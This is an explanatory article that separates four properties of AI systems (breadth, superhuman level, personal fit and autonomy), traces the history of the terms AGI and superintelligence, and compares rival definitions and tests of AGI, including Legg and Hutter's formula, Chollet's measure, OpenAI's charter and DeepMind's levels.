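# AGI, superintelligence, personal intelligence and autonomy: four different properties of AI systems

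## The four terms and the four questions they answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities are about as broad as a person's and, on most definitions, at least at the human level. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Personal intelligence has no settled scholarly definition, but companies use the phrase to describe what an AI system stores about one user and how well it serves that user's goals. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. Writers who explain these terms to the public often treat two or three of them as the same property.

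In a glossary on AI and human rights, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's entry *Artificial General Intelligence* uses AGI and superintelligence as two names for a theoretical system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. The system would also work across domains "with full autonomy". (The lab marks the entry as still at the research stage, so the wording may change.) The entry then gives machines' superior cognitive abilities as the reason humans could lose control. But because the definition already includes full autonomy, a reader can't tell whether the danger comes from the ability or from the lack of supervision.

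The consumer technology site Tom's Guide merges the terms differently in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'*, published in July 2025, the day after Meta's chief executive released a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. The article says that superintelligence is Meta's term for AGI, and that AGI essentially means an AI with its own consciousness, able to form goals without human guidance. The letter mentions neither AGI nor consciousness, and the goals in it belong to the user. Zuckerberg describes a system that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Readers of the article would have expected a very different product, an AI that pursues its own goals.

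### The four questions

Four questions are enough to distinguish these explanations. How wide is the range of tasks the system can do or learn? How far do its abilities exceed people's? Whose life and goals does it fit? And how much does it do without a person?

Very simple machines show that a "yes" to one question need not bring the others with it.

| System | How broad? | How far above people? | Fitted to whom? | How independent? |
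|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | Far above | Nobody in particular | Idle until someone presses a key |
| Early large language model | Almost any topic that fits in text | Mostly below | Nobody in particular | One reply to each request |
| Assistant with one person's calendar | Appointments only | No better than a good secretary | That one person | Answers when its owner asks |
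| Thermostat | One temperature | No better than a patient person with a thermometer | Whoever is in the room | Runs for months alone |

A large language model, the core of today's chatbots, is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that the level of intelligence is a second dimension, independent of generality. The article's examples are the calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first language models, which were general but barely articulate.

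All four answers come in degrees. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday said ChatGPT was more general than the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, but still much less general than people. Likewise, an assistant can have access to just one person's calendar, or to the calendar and ten years of letters.

Tom's Guide conflated operating without supervision with choosing one's own goals. A machine can do a great deal without supervision and still choose none of its goals. The thermostat, for example, runs on its own, but a person sets the temperature it maintains.

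The terms overlap more than the questions do. To be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, a machine must outdo people in nearly every field, so a chess engine is only a narrow superhuman system. Most definitions of AGI require a minimum level of ability as well as breadth. A superintelligence would therefore normally count as an AGI too, which explains some of the public confusion between the terms. But a system as broad as a person and about as capable would be an AGI without being anywhere near a superintelligence.

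### Tasks, baselines and tests

The most basic idea needed to answer the four questions for a real system is the task, a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as adding a column of figures or translating a letter. Tasks differ enormously in size. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, describes a proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo to grade them by how long a person would need to do them. On his scale, a "1-second AGI" does most of the things a person can do in one second, such as recognising the objects in a picture, while a "1-month AGI" could develop a new app.

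A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score measures performance on those tasks, and inferring general ability from it is often unreliable. The computer scientist Pei Wang criticizes this inference in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), his online introduction to the field. He writes that when people announce that a system has some capability, they have often demonstrated one instance of it rather than proficiency across most cases.

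Saying that a score is above or below the human level requires a human baseline, meaning the result that people get on the same tasks. Sources differ on which people to use. AISafety.info defines "human-level AI" as able to solve most of the cognitive problems that an average human can, while Bostrom compares machines with the best human brains. Marcus's *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* describes work by more than 30 authors, which he also signed, that uses the well-educated adult. The same score can beat the average person and lose to the expert, so a headline that reads "human-level" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. There is also an older worry about using people as the standard at all. Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that machine abilities look uneven because people have made themselves the standard, and that people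 would look uneven by another standard too, since they reason adaptively but have skulls that limit how much they can store. That seems right, and it is a reason to report results task by task, but "far above people" still has no meaning without a baseline.

The definition that Marcus signed also shows how a definition differs from an operational test. It requires an AI to match or exceed an educated adult's "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Readers know roughly what that means, but they could still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. To turn the definition into an operational test, someone has to specify the tasks, the adults used for comparison and the pass mark. Different judges should then reach the same verdict.

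AGI has many definitions and, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes, no agreed one. Someone who names a definition and a test can be right or wrong about whether a system passes, although whether passing should count as AGI remains a matter of opinion. Wang therefore goes a little too far in concluding that claims that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, are only personal opinions.

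It also matters whether the system under test is a model or an agent. A model is the trained program alone. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model inside software, which testers call the harness, that lets it act in steps. The harness gives the model tools such as a web browser, keeps a record of what has happened, and feeds the result of each step back in until the job is finished. If a user asks for a train ticket, a model will explain how to buy one, while an agent can open the railway's site, compare departures and pay. The same model may therefore do little on its own initiative in one harness and much more in another, so anyone making a claim about "the AI" should specify whether the test was of a model or an agent.

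Finally, a system's capacity for autonomy, which is what it could do unaided, differs from its permitted autonomy, which is what its operators let it do without asking. A company may deploy an agent that is able to buy the ticket but require a human signature on every purchase. The gap between the two can be wide, and it can change quickly when someone changes a setting, even if the model stays the same. "Full autonomy" in the Rutgers glossary could mean either kind.

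### Where the words came from

Superintelligence is the oldest of the ideas, though it first had another name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Good's definition covers both how capable the machine is and how wide its range of abilities is. It doesn't require independence, although the explosion is much easier to imagine if nobody has to approve each new design.

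By Wang's account, AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine, but in the 1970s and 1980s its mainstream moved to special-purpose programs, partly because the original problem had turned out to be so hard. This left the people who still wanted to build a thinking machine without a word for it.

In 1997, the researcher Mark Gubrud used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future wars. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition already mixes breadth of ability with level of ability. Gubrud expected the two to arrive together because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability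 at once. It would never tire, would have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. His argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how soon one property follows the other, and stating or doubting it requires separate words for the two.

Bostrom introduced "superintelligence" to the discussion at almost the same time. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

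Gubrud's phrase went unnoticed, and the name that stuck has a separate origin. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is also real, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told this story in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He said he thought the term lacked pizazz but took it because nobody had sent a better one. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Marcus also credits Peter Voss with helping to coin the term. Sources differ on the year of the book, with Goertzel dating it to 2005, Wang to 2006 and IBM to 2007. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and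 annual conferences began in 2008.

Wang reports that many of the people who revived the term "AGI" used it to mean the original AI, adding the "G" to distinguish it from problem-specific work. Goertzel, one of the people most responsible for the term, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real intelligence is totally general. He says that he later gave a formal definition of the generality of intelligence, which he deliberately kept distinct from its degree.

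The last of the four terms, "personal", came from companies. In May 2023 the start-up Inflection AI released a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Inflection AI's *An Inflection point* presented Pi as a possible coach, confidante or sounding board, and the company's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described it to Fortune (2023) as an AI that intimately understands one individual's needs and preferences. Apple (2024) introduced its Apple Intelligence software as "the personal intelligence system" for its phones and computers, using "personal" to mean that the software draws on the user's own context. None of these descriptions requires the AI to outdo human experts at anything. In July 2025 Zuckerberg combined "personal" with the most demanding of the terms to make "personal superintelligence". In a later letter, which PPC Land quotes, he distinguishes Meta from laboratories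 that build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, entirely on the basis of whom the AI serves.

By then the meaning of AGI had drifted toward superintelligence. Musser begins with the outsiders around Goertzel, who expected AGI to lead sooner or later to artificial superintelligence (ASI) because, as Goertzel tells him, the human level is "an arbitrary point". (Musser says they were using the name AGI in the 1990s, which is too early if the name dates from about 2002.) Business leaders then took up the term, and lately the idea of generality seems to have merged with that of superhuman intelligence. Musser relies mainly on Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that many people who now talk about AGI mean ASI, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Agüera y Arcas has a stake in this, since he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that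 year's language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By their definition, AGI was achieved before most people noticed, and it is still a future goal only if the term also implies superhuman intelligence.

Musser describes the drift from experience but doesn't count how people use the word, so its extent is uncertain. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, confirms that it happens. The essay's definition begins "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and continues in words very close to Bostrom's, which sets the bar for AGI as high as any in the literature. The US executive branch has since moved in the opposite direction, using "Super Intelligence" from 29 September 2026 as its name for all AI, at any level of ability.

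### Neighbouring terms, and consciousness

Three other terms appear in the same debates. "Strong AI" was the philosopher John Searle's name for the thesis that a computer program can have a mind in exactly the same sense that people do, though many writers use it loosely to mean AGI. Holden Karnofsky, cited by AISafety.info, defines "transformative AI" as AI with an impact at least as big as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. This definition classifies systems by their effect on society, whatever abilities produce it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it to include both expert-level ability in many fields and long unsupervised work.

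Goertzel turned down "strong AI" as a title partly because Searle had tied the term to a claim about minds, and Goertzel wanted to talk about what machines can do. He also thought it rude to call everyone else's systems weak, given how well Deep Blue played chess. Gubrud had written that his systems need not be "conscious", and Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences. Whether a machine has experiences is therefore a fifth question, which can't be determined from its scores on the other four.

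## What AGI means: the rival definitions

In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, such as performance on tasks, replacing human workers or learning new skills efficiently, and concludes that they measure different quantities. If that is right, better evidence about a system won't by itself end the argument over whether it is an AGI.

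### Achieving goals in many environments

The most abstract definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chess programs, without assuming human senses or goals. They distilled a large collection of earlier definitions into the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

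In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent learns its goal from the reward, without language, much as a dog learns from treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes its guess.

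The score adds up the agent's results over every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment's weight in the sum is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

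There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence, and their weights ensure that agents that share it do well on average.

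An example with two environments shows how the sum works. Suppose that the shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the shortest program for chess is 10 bits long (real ones would be far longer), and that a perfect player could collect a total reward of 1 in either. The coin game then has a weight of 1/8 and chess a weight of 1/1,024. A chess computer that collects the full reward in chess and none in the coin game scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An all-rounder that collects half the reward in the coin game and a tenth of it in chess scores 0.5/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.063, which is 64 times as much. If both games had a weight of 1, the chess computer would score 1 and the all-rounder 0.6.

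Legg and Hutter reach the same ranking for real machines, placing Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation. But the toy version also shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify those weights. The objection has some force, because medicine takes a very long program to describe, so being brilliant at it adds almost nothing to an agent's score, however much people might care about medicine.

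Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a practical test, and they defend this choice by analogy with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could build a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that this is not straightforward.

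The formula also doesn't specify a human-level score. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter aren't sure where people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms do. Without a known human score, the formula can be used to rank agents by generality but not to establish that one is as general as a person.

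### Learning new skills from little

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that measuring skill is a mistake, because developers can use unlimited training data or enough hand-coded knowledge to raise a system's skill at any task without making it better at handling something new. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and probably could have learned other things with it. A chess program's skill came from its programmers and, in Chollet's view, showed their intelligence, so people were wrong to draw the same conclusion about the program.

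He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the technical notation, his formula is:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of} \left[ \text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

The priors are the part of a solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, so if a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons, another ninety on the same material don't count against it. The value is a weight that the evaluator chooses, for instance to give more importance to tasks that matter to people.

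Generalization difficulty measures how far the simplest program that fits the training examples falls short on later ones. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so a short program that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labelled "true". The short program gets it wrong, but a longer one that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest gets it right. If the simplest program also works on the later examples, the task has a difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

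Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but priors and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. By this measure, the system that needed less is four times as intelligent, though both would score the same on a test of skill alone.

Under Chollet's definition, the intelligence may not belong to the trained model. When a neural network is trained to play a game, he counts the procedure that builds and trains it as the "intelligent system" and the finished network as a "skill program", the procedure's output. A company that announces an AGI usually means a finished model. The distinction between system and output is less clear for an agent that keeps learning while it works, though Chollet says a real-world evaluation should include the whole system as it adapts.

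The formula leaves out time, electricity and computing power, all of which he lists as possible additions. It also includes no threshold for how efficient a system must be to count as an AGI. In his view, a fair comparison with people requires the same range of tasks, the same target level of skill and similar built-in knowledge. He published the definition with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make such comparisons possible.

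*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that this kind of efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but grants that it is one sign of intelligence. That seems fair. If a good doctor took twenty years to learn medicine, patients have no reason to mind, but the twenty years are relevant to how the doctor would manage in an unfamiliar profession.

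### Doing most of the work people pay for

The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates the wording to 2018. The definition is based on performance in the labour market and does not mention learning. It contains several conditions, and a system could meet some of them and fail others.

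"Highly autonomous" means that the system must work largely independently. A system that does superb legal work, but only while a lawyer prompts it at each step, doesn't qualify. The charter leaves open whether a system must be able to act autonomously or be permitted to. Suppose a system writes contracts better than any lawyer, but the law requires a human to sign each one. This requirement doesn't matter if autonomy means capacity, but if it means permission, the system could become AGI just because a parliament repealed the requirement.

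"Outperform humans" requires a system to do better than people, so matching them isn't enough. The charter doesn't specify which people. "Most" sets how much of the work the system must cover, but the charter doesn't specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages. "Economically valuable work" limits the definition to work that has a price.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind review this definition along with eight other ideas of AGI. They credit it with offering a yardstick but doubt that economic value covers all of intelligence, citing artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also object that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value, so legal or social obstacles could keep a capable machine from counting as AGI. They would ask whether a system could replace labour, rather than whether it has.

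Physical work such as cleaning, building and nursing is economically valuable, and a definition of AGI that includes it seems to require robots. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI didn't intend to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics research in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop a line of research without changing its mind about what its goal includes.

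OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. A machine that answered every question better than experts and acted only when asked would fit this description but not the charter's. In 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reported that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had, although OpenAI's *our principles* still mentions collaboration with "other AGI efforts".

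The definition's wording matters because a commitment in OpenAI's charter depends on it. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Estimating that chance requires first deciding whether AGI must be able to do physical work through robots and work that requires a signature.

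### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, as engineers have done for self-driving cars. They grade a system by performance (how it compares with people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks at which it reaches a given standard). The examples in their matrix date from September 2023.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow system | General system |
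|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
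| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A machine that writes English, for example, is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a much higher standard than comparison with everyone in the world.

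A general system's level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. If there are 100 tasks and "most" means more than half, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 60 and fails the other 40 completely is a Competent AGI. A system that beats 99 per cent of skilled adults on 45 tasks but falls just below the median on the other 55 is only Emerging. The rule makes sense for measuring breadth of competence, but it doesn't measure usefulness, and many employers would prefer the second system. Morris and colleagues recognise that performance will be uneven and ask developers to publish the mix of levels a system reaches on different tasks. In 2023, for example, language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy.

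The framework classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Consciousness and resemblance to the brain are therefore irrelevant, although the latter was part of Gubrud's 1997 definition. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. An AGI does need what the framework calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, outside the matrix.

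Morris and colleagues took the learning condition partly from two earlier definitions. In a 2015 book, Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that isn't specialised but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. In 2022, Marcus defined it as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better. He proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tests to a definition. They accept that failing some of these might show a system isn't an AGI, but they don't think passing all five would prove that it is.

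The matrix offers a way to compare rival definitions. Morris and colleagues match Shanahan's definition with Competent AGI and the OpenAI charter's with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Yet *Four Phases of AGI* puts the charter's definition at roughly the human level, by which it means systems that can do many, though not necessarily all, of the valuable tasks people normally do. Both readings are possible because the charter doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform, and outperforming the best one per cent is much harder than outperforming the average worker.

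The matrix divides generality much more crudely than performance, into only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This looks like an improvement, because the matrix has no column for an assistant that handles all of a company's accounts, which is broader than a spelling checker but far narrower than ChatGPT.

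The placements are also approximate, as Morris and colleagues say, because there is no standard set of tasks to base them on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, says existing efforts still miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes starting from a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match. Until there are agreed tasks for each ability, two careful judges could put the same system in different rows.

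### Were language models already general in 2023?

Most of the definitions above placed AGI in the future when they were written. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the models of 2023 had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people will recognise them decades from now as its first true examples. They cite the models' range, which included discussing almost any topic, working in several languages, handling more than text, and picking up some tasks from a few examples or none. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that the same models invented citations and court cases, repeated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but they don't consider these flaws a reason not to call them AGI.

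Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that language is "AGI-complete", because predicting words well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world and so involves many other tasks. He was answering the objection that a language model only predicts the next word and is therefore as specialised as a chess engine. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, but he says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in the models. He adds that the models can now call on other software where they are weak. That is fair, but it applies to a model with tools, and the original claim was about models alone.

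Morris and colleagues accept the range but deny that it is enough. They argue that if a model can write code but can't be relied on to get it right, its generality isn't yet good enough to count. They put this definition on their Emerging level, which makes the dispute look smaller than it sounds, because both sides agree that the systems were general but weak. Marcus (2023) disagreed more strongly. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, he placed the claim in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Those earlier mistakes are a reason for caution, but they can't settle whether this claim was also wrong.

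Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power for the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it also takes into account computing power, which Chollet left out. It doesn't contradict Agüera y Arcas, because a system can learn very wastefully and still end up able to do a very wide range of things. Whether such a system is an AGI depends on whether "general" describes what a system can do now or how readily it could take up something else.

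Goertzel had been using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an argument against calling the model superhuman, but it has little bearing on generality, since a machine that did everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would meet most definitions of AGI. The lack of creativity matters more for generality, because it would mean there are tasks the model can't do.

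The 2023 claim has since gained more supporters. According to Johnson, who writes for the University of California San Diego, four of its academics from the humanities, social sciences and data science argue in a *Nature* Comment that AGI has arrived because AI now reasons, learns and solves problems at a level comparable to people. This is a stronger claim than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig needed to make, because it concerns how well AI performs tasks as well as how wide a range it can handle.

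### Should researchers drop the term?

Some people avoid the term "AGI" because it has so many meanings. Dario Amodei finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. That term avoids the associations, but it covers both expertise and long unsupervised work, so anyone who uses it still has to ask whether a given system has the expertise, can work unsupervised for long periods, or both.

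Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to the word "general". He holds that human intelligence is specialised and seems general to people only because they never think of the problems they cannot grasp. Legg and Hutter's doubts about the human brain and Goertzel's concession about real intelligence support this view. LeCun may well be right about people, but his argument is a stronger objection to the name "AGI" than to most of the definitions. A definition that requires a machine's abilities to be about as broad as a person's does not depend on how broad a person's abilities are in some absolute sense.

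*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes using AGI as the field's guiding aim, and collects sample definitions that differ widely. Marcus's definition requires something comparable to human intelligence, while another applies only to AI that is better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Two laboratories could therefore both say they are aiming at AGI and have quite different machines in mind.

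Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based purely on performance, but not under the DeepMind levels, Chollet's definition or the educated-adult definition that Marcus signed. The claim couldn't be settled under OpenAI's economic definition, for lack of evidence about machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that other people would need to repeat the exercise. It is still plausible that the results vary this much, given how differently the definitions work.

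Morris and colleagues defend the term by pointing out that companies have already built it into their goals and that researchers use it in their predictions and warnings. A shared definition would let people compare models, assess risks and give regulators clear criteria. *Four Phases of AGI* describes one person who says that AGI arrived a year ago and another who says that it will be millions of times smarter than people. The essay suggests that both may have good reasons and be talking about different machines. It keeps the word AGI for the whole range and divides that range into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent phases.

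These arguments support agreeing on definitions more than they support the term "AGI" itself. An imperfect term can still help people coordinate a little, since everyone at a meeting about AGI knows roughly what the subject is. The meaning of any replacement would probably drift too once companies began to advertise with it. Very little is lost by keeping "AGI" as the name of the subject and specifying a definition whenever someone claims that it has arrived.

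The table gives the conditions that each definition sets.

| Definition | Breadth | Superhuman level | Autonomy | Physical work | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, over all computable environments | No, it is a scale without a pass mark | No | No | Indirectly, since slow learners miss rewards |
| Chollet | Over whatever range of tasks the evaluator chooses | No | No | Only if the evaluator includes it | Yes, counted in information rather than time |
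| OpenAI, charter | Yes, most economically valuable work | Yes, but it doesn't specify which humans | Yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, "generally smarter" | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Yes, most cognitive tasks | No, the median skilled adult | No | No | It must learn new skills, at no set speed |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Marcus, 2022 | Yes | No, comparable to people is enough | No | Yes, in the cooking trial | Flexibility, at no set speed |
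| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Yes, many fields | Expert level | Yes | No | No |

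## Tests proposed for AGI, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out a test for the definition that Marcus signed, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. The test scores a system from 0 to 100 per cent, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is much narrower. It uses games without instructions to measure how efficiently a system learns in an unfamiliar setting. In September 2026, a very high score on ARC-AGI-3 helped start a public argument about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an AGI.

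### A score based on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many kinds of mental tests and analysing which scores correlate. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, for example, the two tests probably draw on the same ability. More than a century of this analysis has produced a list of broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

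Hendrycks and colleagues turn the list into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to a rule the tester never states. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of mouldy crisps, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask for an address that came up earlier in the day.

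The paper specifies abilities and sample tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system by hand and substitute better tests as they appear. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. The table gives the paper's scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
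| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total was about double GPT-4's, mostly because of gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. They could recall facts from their training but couldn't reliably learn something one day and use it the next. GPT-5 came out a year before Astra, so its score of 57 per cent doesn't measure the AI of late 2026.

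Two systems with the same total score can have very different abilities. Suppose system A gets full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory retrieval and speed, and nothing in the other four domains, while system B gets 6 out of 10 in every domain. Both score 60 per cent. If a small firm uses A as its bookkeeper, A will solve any accounting problem the owner types in, but it can't read a scanned receipt, and by the next morning it will have forgotten whatever the owner taught it about the firm. B makes mistakes in everything but remembers at least some of the corrections. A system could even score 90 per cent without storing any new memories, which would make it unsuitable for most jobs that last longer than a day.

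Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally, in order to favour breadth. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's total would drop from 57 to about 51 per cent. A system with full marks in every domain would score 100 per cent under any weights, so the score is better at showing whether a system meets the definition than how close it is.

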